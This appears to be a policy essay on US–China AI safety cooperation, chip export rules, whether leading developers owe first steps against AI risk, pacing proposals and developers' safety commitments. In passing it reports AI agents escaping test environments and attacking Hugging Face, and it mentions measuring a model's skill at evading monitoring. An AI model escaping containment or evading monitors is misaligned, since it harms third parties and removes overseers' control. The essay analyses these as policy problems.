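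Both sides also have reasons to stay silent. A Chinese company that admitted losing control of a model might soon face American sanctions. Aviation has a partial remedy for this. American pilots who promptly report accidentally breaking a rule to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty. The two governments could similarly promise not to base sanctions on an alert, although Congress might not feel bound by that promise.

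This channel would work poorly for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, no Chinese laboratory will notice and Beijing will have nothing to report. Bessent has complained that attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models, and the channel would do little to stop them.

### China's alternative

China also wants a larger forum. It issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, followed in 2024 by a plan for building AI skills in poorer countries and in 2025 by a global action plan. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. China presents its proposal as open to everyone, especially developing countries, while the United States has gathered selected partners in Pax Silica. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships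 with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

Chinese officials and state media also argue that the United States, as the leading country, should do more. China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) cites experts who want the United States to open up its technology, work with developing countries (including China, in their view) and take the lead in preventing risks. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made a milder version of this argument in an interview with Newsweek. He said that the two countries shared a special responsibility to install "guardrails and brakes", that decoupling and isolation were the real sources of risk, and that facts had proven that open source does not create insecurity.

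Part of the American reply is an objection to global governance, which Kratsios made at the Security Council and restated after the September summit. Opening the technology would also mean giving away what his memo accused Chinese entities of stealing.

Others distrust what China would put into shared rules. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) point to a Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark that tests how models handle "sensitive politics" such as territorial claims. If a ministry in another country adopted the benchmark, it would be grading models partly on their answers about Taiwan. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of Chinese rules to raise costs for American companies. But they think the United States should respond by taking part in multilateral bodies and shaping the rules itself, which is nearly the opposite of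 what the administration has done at the UN.

China's argument combines two requests that need separate answers. The first is that the country with the strongest models go first in testing them and reporting accidents, which is sensible and gives away very little. The second is that it open the models. Open weights let outsiders study a model, as Xie could fairly say, but nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be good at hacking hospitals. Xie's claim that the facts have settled whether to open models is much too strong.

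The premise that the United States is far ahead is also getting weaker. China Daily itself cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 3 per cent on benchmark scores after a DeepSeek release in September, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year. Benchmarks can exaggerate convergence, since two models that both score over 95 out of 100 can't be more than five points apart, even if they differ widely on harder work. Still, if the gap is closing, the duties that China assigns to the leading country will increasingly apply to China too.

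### The chip rule of November 2026

The Department of Commerce announced new chip restrictions on Monday 16 November, and they took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met. The licence requirement affects data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, but its main target is China. American controls already stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but they could still rent computing power from data centres abroad that had them, which the rule is meant to prevent.

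Bessent said the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to build their own. He called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, limiting chip sales is a safety measure because it slows a rival whose precautions the United States cannot check.

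That holds only if American developers use the extra time well. If the rule delays Chinese laboratories by six months, an American company could spend those months on more careful testing or on getting further ahead, and the rule requires neither. The rule may also leave the United States with less information. A foreign data centre with an American licence can keep records of who rents its chips and for how long. Once Chinese companies train their models on Chinese chips at home, American officials will find it much harder to tell how much computing power they are using.

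China has an obvious reason to object to the rule, and its officials had complained about such restrictions in Geneva in 2024. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to the détente. The Shenzhen meeting still went ahead, and Xinhua's reports of it contain nothing about chips. Xi may have raised chips in private, but he did not publicly make safety talks conditional on getting them.

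### Whether rivalry rules out cooperation

Sceptics of the talks have a serious case, because much of what would make the other side's AI safer would also make it stronger. If American officials explained how they test models for cyberattack capability, for example, they would also reveal which attacks they think a model could carry out. An agreement that neither side can verify also benefits whichever side breaks it. The Heritage Foundation concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would aim to limit risks, not resolve the core conflicts.

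Limiting risks can still be valuable. In 1972, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, and they kept the agreement for the rest of the Cold War. Each navy benefited when the other followed the rules, regardless of which had more ships. Violations were also easy to see, such as when a Soviet destroyer cut across an American ship's bow.

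In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones to show its anger over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Both countries still cared about the climate and about avoiding collisions at sea, but this common interest was not enough to keep the talks going.

The incident channel resembles the naval agreement in the more important respect, because each country is better off if the other reports an escaped agent, even if one of them is two years ahead. False reports would be harder to spot than a badly steered destroyer, but the country receiving them could check some of the details. The understanding on military decisions is weaker, because no outsider can tell whether an officer made a decision or a machine made it for him.

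Bessent's exchange on testing could be safe or risky, depending on the subject. Methods for sealing a test environment seem safe to share, since a Chinese laboratory that copied them would be less likely to let an agent escape and harm American hospitals. Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, suggested another narrow subject in China Daily when he said both countries had a definite interest in preventing hackers from manipulating AI. The United States should not share lists of the most effective attacks.

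Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the new emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). For AI, those contacts are still tied to trade. The tariff truce runs out in January, and its renewal probably depends on the next meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the officials who built the incident channel will also be the ones fighting over tariffs. A separate office with its own staff, who exchanged test messages with the other country every month, would be more likely to get an answer in a crisis.

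## Why leading developers might owe the first steps against risk

China's claim that the leading country should act first is one version of an argument that people also make about companies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models put people at risk who never agreed to it, such as patients in a hospital that criminals could attack with a model's help.
2. Somebody has to start reducing the risk before laws or settled habits tell everyone what to do.
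3. The duty to start falls most heavily on whoever creates the risk, sees it first, can reduce it most cheaply, gains most from the technology and makes the choices that others copy.
4. Leading developers fit that description better than anyone else.
5. They can take some useful steps without making the danger worse.

The conclusion is that leading developers owe the first steps. This leaves open how much they must do and what their followers owe later.

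The version of the argument about countries replaces the developers with the United States, so it needs the extra premise that a government is responsible for what companies on its territory do. International law offers some support for this premise. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State.

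Companies and countries control different things, so one can do its part while the other does not. A company can delay a model on its own, but it cannot make its competitors do the same. A government can set rules for all its companies and negotiate with other governments, but it often learns of a danger late. Any duty the United States has would remain even if Anthropic behaved well, and OpenAI would still have to do its part if the US government did nothing.

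### They create the risk

Economists have long argued that a factory will pollute too much if other people suffer the harm. In 1972 the OECD recommended that polluters pay for the measures needed to control their pollution, and in the Rio Declaration of 1992 governments endorsed the wider principle that polluters should bear the cost of pollution. A developer is in a similar position if its model helps criminals shut down a hospital, because the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss.

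*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, explains why this risk is hard to control later. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people. The paper recommends that developers assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the models and keep monitoring them afterwards.

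The comparison with pollution works better for accidents than for misuse. A criminal who chooses to attack a hospital with AI shares the blame with whoever supplied the tool. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no criminal was involved, so that case is closer to a factory emitting its own smoke.

### They see it first

A developer's staff may work with a model for months before the public knows it exists. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders cannot see inside AI companies and proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

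Under product liability law, a manufacturer that knows about a hidden danger must usually warn its customers, even if it cannot remove the danger. Applied to AI, this rule is a stronger reason to disclose risks than to slow down, because the first company to learn of a danger is not necessarily the best one to fix it.

The American government has a smaller advantage of the same kind. It often gets to test American models before other governments do, so it may be the only government able to warn an ally about a model, though only about what companies have shown it.

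### They can reduce it most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This "cheapest cost avoider" need not have done anything wrong, because the rule is meant to give that party a reason to prevent accidents.

Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to train a model to refuse requests for hospital malware. If 6,000 hospitals instead each had to spend $100,000 on extra defences, they would spend $600 million in total. The developer should act even if the criminals deserve all the blame.

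The same test can assign the first steps to someone other than the developer. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maker can probably repair it more cheaply than the developer can stop every model from finding it. The developer's cheapest contribution may be to warn the maker early. If anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model in an afternoon, the $5 million achieves very little, and the hospitals will need their defences anyway.

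### They gain most

Moral philosophers often argue that people who benefit from a harmful activity should help pay its costs, even if they did not cause the harm. Leading developers expect large benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has advertised a $30 trillion potential market as it prepares to go public. That figure is the size of the market the company hopes to compete in, not its expected profit, but it suggests the company can afford some testing.

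*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also says developers should bear the burden of showing that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

Benefiting from AI seems the weakest of the five grounds on its own. A patient whom AI cures may gain more than any shareholder, but few people would say she should pay for safety tests. Companies that copy the leader's methods also benefit. A large gain is a good reason to pay a large share of the cost, but it does not show who should act first.

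### Their early choices become defaults

Companies and customers often keep an early design because changing it later is expensive. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote for the state's governor in 2025, used the early internet to show how such choices can last for decades. The internet's designers paid little attention to security, and people have been adding it since.

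In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that new recruits to Anthropic often mention one of its safety practices as a reason for joining. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which he says then become "much more interested" in the practice. He calls the general idea a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, which can pull others along more forcefully.

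This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, so it deserves some caution. Bad habits can spread the same way. If the leader starts releasing models after two days of testing, a competitor that takes two months will have trouble explaining the delay to its investors. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a company that sets an excellent example could also leave everyone less time to follow it.

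### Leading countries and the climate analogy

The closest precedent for a duty on leading countries is the United Nations climate convention of 1992. It gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country must help, but "the developed country Parties should take the lead in combating climate change". Rich countries had emitted most of the greenhouse gases and had more money to deal with them.

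The first attempt to turn this into binding targets went badly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for a fixed list of industrialised countries and none for China or India. Months before governments adopted it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement without commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. China became the largest annual emitter about a decade later and still had no target under the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country submits its own plan.

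Leadership in AI can change much faster than the stock of carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. A model from 2023 adds little to today's danger, so a company's historical responsibility matters less than what it is building now. A fixed list of leading countries would probably become outdated even faster than Kyoto's. It would make more sense to assign duties to any country whose companies train a model above an agreed capability level, which would include China as soon as its companies reached that level.

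In another tradition, great powers have special duties because of their power rather than their past. Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that great powers have special rights as well as special duties, and that other countries must recognise both. The "special responsibility" that China's ambassador invoked belongs to this tradition. Some American developers agree at least on who should lead. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for shared international standards and has a section titled "The United States should lead". But if special duties must come with special rights, other countries may ask what rights they would be granting in return.

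### What counts as early

Developers can act early in two senses, before anyone has suffered harm and before any rules exist. Acting before harm occurs matters most when a mistake can't be undone, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Rules may also be slow to arrive. A management standard took more than three years to write, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so a company that waits for instructions could release several generations of products before receiving any.

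Developers can also act before their rivals catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. The year before, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The shrinking gap between top American and Chinese models also suggests that open-weight models are catching up, because many of the Chinese models have open weights. According to China Daily, that gap fell from about 9 per cent on benchmark scores in May to 3 per cent in September.

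Converting a gap in benchmark scores into months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising, and both comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. Still, a lag of a few months between closed and open models seems more realistic than one of several years. If a closed model can break into hospital networks and an equally capable open model will arrive in three months, hospitals have about that long to fix their systems. A developer that waits until training is finished to test for dangerous abilities may use up much of that time.

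### A worked example

Two equally strong companies can each take a precaution against a disaster that would hurt both. A company that takes it gives up 3 units of value, and each company then gains 2. If only one acts, it loses 1 overall while its competitor gains 2 without acting. If both act, each gives up 3 and gains 4, a net gain of 1. Neither will therefore act alone, although both would welcome an agreement to act together.

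Now suppose one of the developers is well ahead. It has more customers to lose and would get most of the blame, so it gains 4 from its own precaution instead of 2, with everything else unchanged.

| Who takes the precaution | Two equal companies | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | Leader 0, follower 0 |
| Only the first company, or the leader | −1 and 2 | Leader 1, follower 2 |
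| Only the second company, or the follower | 2 and −1 | Leader 2, follower −1 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | Leader 3, follower 1 |

The leader now acts alone, because it gains 1 even if the follower does nothing. The economist Mancur Olson described groups like this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and observed that the smaller members tend to take advantage of the largest one. The follower does so here, because it gets 2 by doing nothing and only 1 by joining in.

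Equal companies need an agreement with inspections, because each would gain by cheating. When one company clearly leads, negotiators can focus on the follower, because the leader will keep its side anyway. But this also means the leader cannot credibly threaten to drop its precaution if the follower refuses, so it needs something to offer. The follower's precaution is worth 2 to each company but costs the follower 3, so a payment of 1.5 from the leader would leave both better off. The leader could also publish its safety tools, and if that cut the follower's cost to 1, the follower would take the precaution without any payment.

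Something like this happened with the ozone layer. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly from avoided skin cancers, even if no other country joined. The United States therefore had a strong reason to go first, and other countries joined through the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, money to help them do so.

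The American estimates for Kyoto were much less favourable, which helps explain why the ozone and Kyoto agreements fared so differently. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. A developer that expects a disaster to destroy its business might be in the position of the United States on ozone. One that expects its competitors to suffer equally, or the public to forget within a month, is more like one of the two equal companies.

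### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In mid-September 2026, Amodei made the most prominent recent call for leading developers to act first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet in six to 12 months.

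Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei did not ask for training to stop, but he thought even an extra year or two of research on current models, before the most dangerous abilities arrive, could greatly reduce the risk.

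Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists Google's leaders among the supporters too. President Trump objected within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins. He dismissed the warnings as exaggerated (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026) but then denied that he was playing down the risk (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Two weeks later he had dinner with Amodei and still opposed a slowdown. His main argument, according to *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026), was that strict rules could let China overtake the United States.

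The Chinese government was no keener on a slowdown. According to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), a foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering", and people in China suspected an attempt to preserve the American lead. The president thought a slowdown would help China, while many in China thought it would help the United States. They can't both be right about the same slowdown, though both could be wrong, and its effect would depend on whom it bound.

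In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

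On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that limits on how far AI exceeds human ability could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

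Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so the two rise and fall together. But Kaplan objected to relying on the loss because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to solve problems.

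Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on a general capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

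Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage of training. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

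Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reached a similar view from outside the companies. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they think a perplexity limit would be good, but worse than other ways of slowing AI development. To show how easily a developer could get around the limit, they imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly but could be just as dangerous.

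Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these problems, including that the measure does not count progress outside the first stage, so the two companies disagree less than they might seem to. Both accept that leading developers should limit themselves, and neither has published a number at which it would stop.

### The cautious may lose to the careless

A company that delays a model gives its customers a reason to go elsewhere. Suppose that the leader in the worked example loses sales worth 2 to the follower whenever it acts alone. Its gain of 1 becomes a loss of 1, so it no longer acts. After an agent escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind.

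The risk of falling behind competitors is a good argument for common rules, but not for doing nothing until they arrive. Many precautions take little time. A developer can report incidents, guard its models against theft and give evaluators access while training continues, and preventing theft also protects its lead. The concern about falling behind is strongest for long delays, where an agreement would also help most.

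Trump applies the argument to countries, and the same distinction holds. A long American pause that China ignored could well leave the United States worse off. Amodei agrees with more of this than Trump's criticism implies. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wants to keep export controls on chips so that authoritarian states do not build the most powerful AI first. They disagree mainly over whether the American lead is large enough to use part of it for safety. If the lead is only a few months, Trump's argument is stronger against delays, but not against incident reports.

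### Companies judge themselves

Karpf asks why the industry should police itself at all, particularly when the company calling for restraint is ahead. A developer that decides both what counts as dangerous and whether its own model meets that definition will be tempted to be lenient. Trump said that the companies in the September accord would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors may be happy to expose each other's failures, but they rarely have access to the evidence.

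Outside evaluators are the usual answer, and one recent case shows how much they can learn and publish. Anthropic gave METR, an independent testing group, access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done this.

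METR's evaluation was much better than a company's unsupported word, but readers still have to trust METR on the points that matter most, and METR depends on the company's permission. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank cannot make its supervisors leave, and the law gives them powers that an invited evaluator lacks. A government could reduce the need to trust METR by letting its own scientists read the redacted evidence in confidence.

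### Incumbents may write rules that shut others out

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large developer can pay for audits that would ruin a start-up, so it might welcome a law that requires them. Garekar reports that Trump's allies call the developers' concerns overblown or self-serving. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of the same thing.

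If the duty falls only on leading developers, it burdens incumbents rather than protecting them from competition, because a start-up owes nothing extra until it builds something comparable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI works partly this way, since its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A shared limit on capability has a more mixed effect. Followers could narrow the gap while the leader waited at the limit, but they could not overtake the leader by exceeding it. If the same few companies chose the limit's level and date, they could time it to suit their own products. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell, and Amodei acknowledges that some coordination would need government support. This legal obstacle is useful because it forces companies to explain a limit to someone outside the industry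 before they adopt it.

### Followers may undo the effect

If an open-weight model can do three months from now what a careful company's model refuses to do today, the company's precaution may seem pointless. In the worked example, the leader gives up 3 for a benefit of 4. If that benefit was supposed to last a year but a follower wipes it out after three months, the leader has given up 3 for a benefit of only 1.

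A three-month delay can still have benefits that outlast it, however. If hospitals use the time to repair flaws that a model found, those repairs will protect them when a less careful developer releases its model. A delay that nobody uses achieves very little, so the leading developer has a reason to pair its caution with help for the people at risk, and to publish methods that make safety easier for the developers behind it.

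How fast followers catch up also depends partly on the leader. Other companies learn from its published research and its models' answers, and investors fund imitators when its products succeed. If the leader slows down, some followers probably will too. Nobody knows how many, and Chinese developers with their own ideas and chips would be the least affected.

### Democratic authority

The last objection, which would remain even if every precaution worked, is that voters did not choose the heads of AI companies, yet a limit on superintelligence would affect medicine, defence and jobs far outside the industry. Altman raised a similar concern in an August interview, saying that society, rather than a few companies, should steer AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). The American president was elected, but he wants to leave AI "exactly where it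 is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

A company that holds back its own model is not overruling the public. No law obliges a developer to build as fast as it can, just as no law obliges a drug company to sell a medicine it considers unsafe. The objection that developers are deciding for the public has more force against a joint limit, because if all the leading developers agreed to stop at the same point, the public would have no other supplier and no vote on the matter. OpenAI's *our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers on serious safety problems before it proceeds. Government involvement matters because an agreement among developers alone would amount to a private decision about everyone's future.

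Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought governments would also have to act. Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Congress could adopt, change or reject them. That would settle the question of authority for Americans, but not for a patient in Nairobi whose hospital is exposed to the same models and who has no vote in American elections or seat on an American board.

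It matters whether other people can reverse a developer's first step. A company that delays a model for three months can release it in the fourth if the public decides that the delay was too timid. But once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can get them back, even if the public decides that publishing them was reckless.

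## What American developers have promised and what they have done

Long before Amodei and Altman called for limits on frontier development, their companies had publicly accepted that they should act early against its risks. American developers have made safety promises to two presidents and at an international summit, and enough time has passed to check some of those promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

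In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the companies' original commitments. They promised to test major new models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models against theft, reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The last two commitments, on research into social harms and on using AI against problems such as cancer,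 were so general that almost any large technology company could claim to meet them.

The July text applied its promises about particular models only to those more powerful than the industry's frontier, then GPT-4. A company slightly behind the frontier could release a model that helped with cyberattacks, and those promises would not cover it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one, which closed this gap for the companies that joined later.

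No official was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, and a company that broke one faced no penalty. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order but not these commitments, and no federal rules have replaced them, so they nominally remain in effect.

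### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each indicator with sufficient evidence.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Membership probably explains part of their lead, because some indicators measure whether a company has joined an information-sharing forum.

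Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score was 17 per cent, or eight of the 48 points available to the 16 companies across three indicators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight.

A score of zero could mean that a company guards its weights poorly or that it says little about how it guards them. Security staff have good reasons not to describe their defences, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their models. The study also counts every indicator equally, so support for student training earns as much as testing by outside experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that future promises should specify what evidence would be enough to show they were kept, and that companies should report on their progress after six months.

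### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four more joined later. The signatories included the main American developers, as well as Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

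A company had to set thresholds in its framework at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it would test for them. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The 2023 commitments had not required companies to stop developing or deploying any model. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and nobody could penalise it for being lenient.

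Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and published it in August.

In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices already in the other frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new science. However, the scores cover only the written frameworks. A company may test its models more carefully than its framework requires, or ignore even an excellent framework under pressure.

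Disputes over whether a company has kept its word can be hard to settle when nobody has the authority to decide them, as happened with Google. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety information some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. Part of the disagreement was over whether an "experimental" release counts as a release, a question a regulator could have answered quickly.

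The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. In its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but its ranking is broadly similar to that of Wang and colleagues, who used a different method. Both assessments came out before the agent incidents of 2026.

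### The testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release. Its successor, CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

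By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can't learn much about whether a model could attack a hospital's network from a version that refuses to try. Government scientists can also run tests in classified settings under these agreements.

This evidence is better than a company's own report because the government collects it. It is less clear what happens after a bad result. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to delay a release. Whether results are good or bad, the public learns little about them because CAISI has published only a small part of its work.

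Sources at leading developers told Axios that they wanted to get cyber defences to the people who needed them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that they also saw partnership as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

### The June order and the talks that followed

Those steps were a real possibility in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft of the June executive order would have made government review compulsory. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico account of three camps in the administration: David Sacks favoured a light touch; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos; and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie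 Wiles, wanted companies to offer the government a first look voluntarily.

Bessent and Wiles got most of what they wanted. Trump postponed the order in May, and the version he signed on 2 June kept the review voluntary and shortened it from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

Ten days later, Anthropic shut off its two most advanced models because the government had ordered it to block foreigners. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore has to consider what officials might do with the result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing law as a formal version of the administration's current approach. That description goes beyond the text of the order, but companies may well experience the current approach as licensing.

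In July, American officials were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad, and that they could be announced within a week. Such standards could have given allies some warning of when they would get access. The accord that companies signed in September has no timetable for releases and leaves foreign access unresolved.

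### The Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities started with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to the state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and later sent a draft to other executives. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text.

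On 29 September, less than a week after the dinner, Trump signed the one-page document with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. (Some reports list xAI, which is part of SpaceX.) Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, however, and Microsoft had accepted government testing in May.

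The accord's four steps had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the Super Intelligence Force. The table combines the steps with the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Step | What the company does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
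| Internal team | Gives staff the job, and enough authority, to oversee those controls | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hires an independent auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Has independent directors review compliance | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

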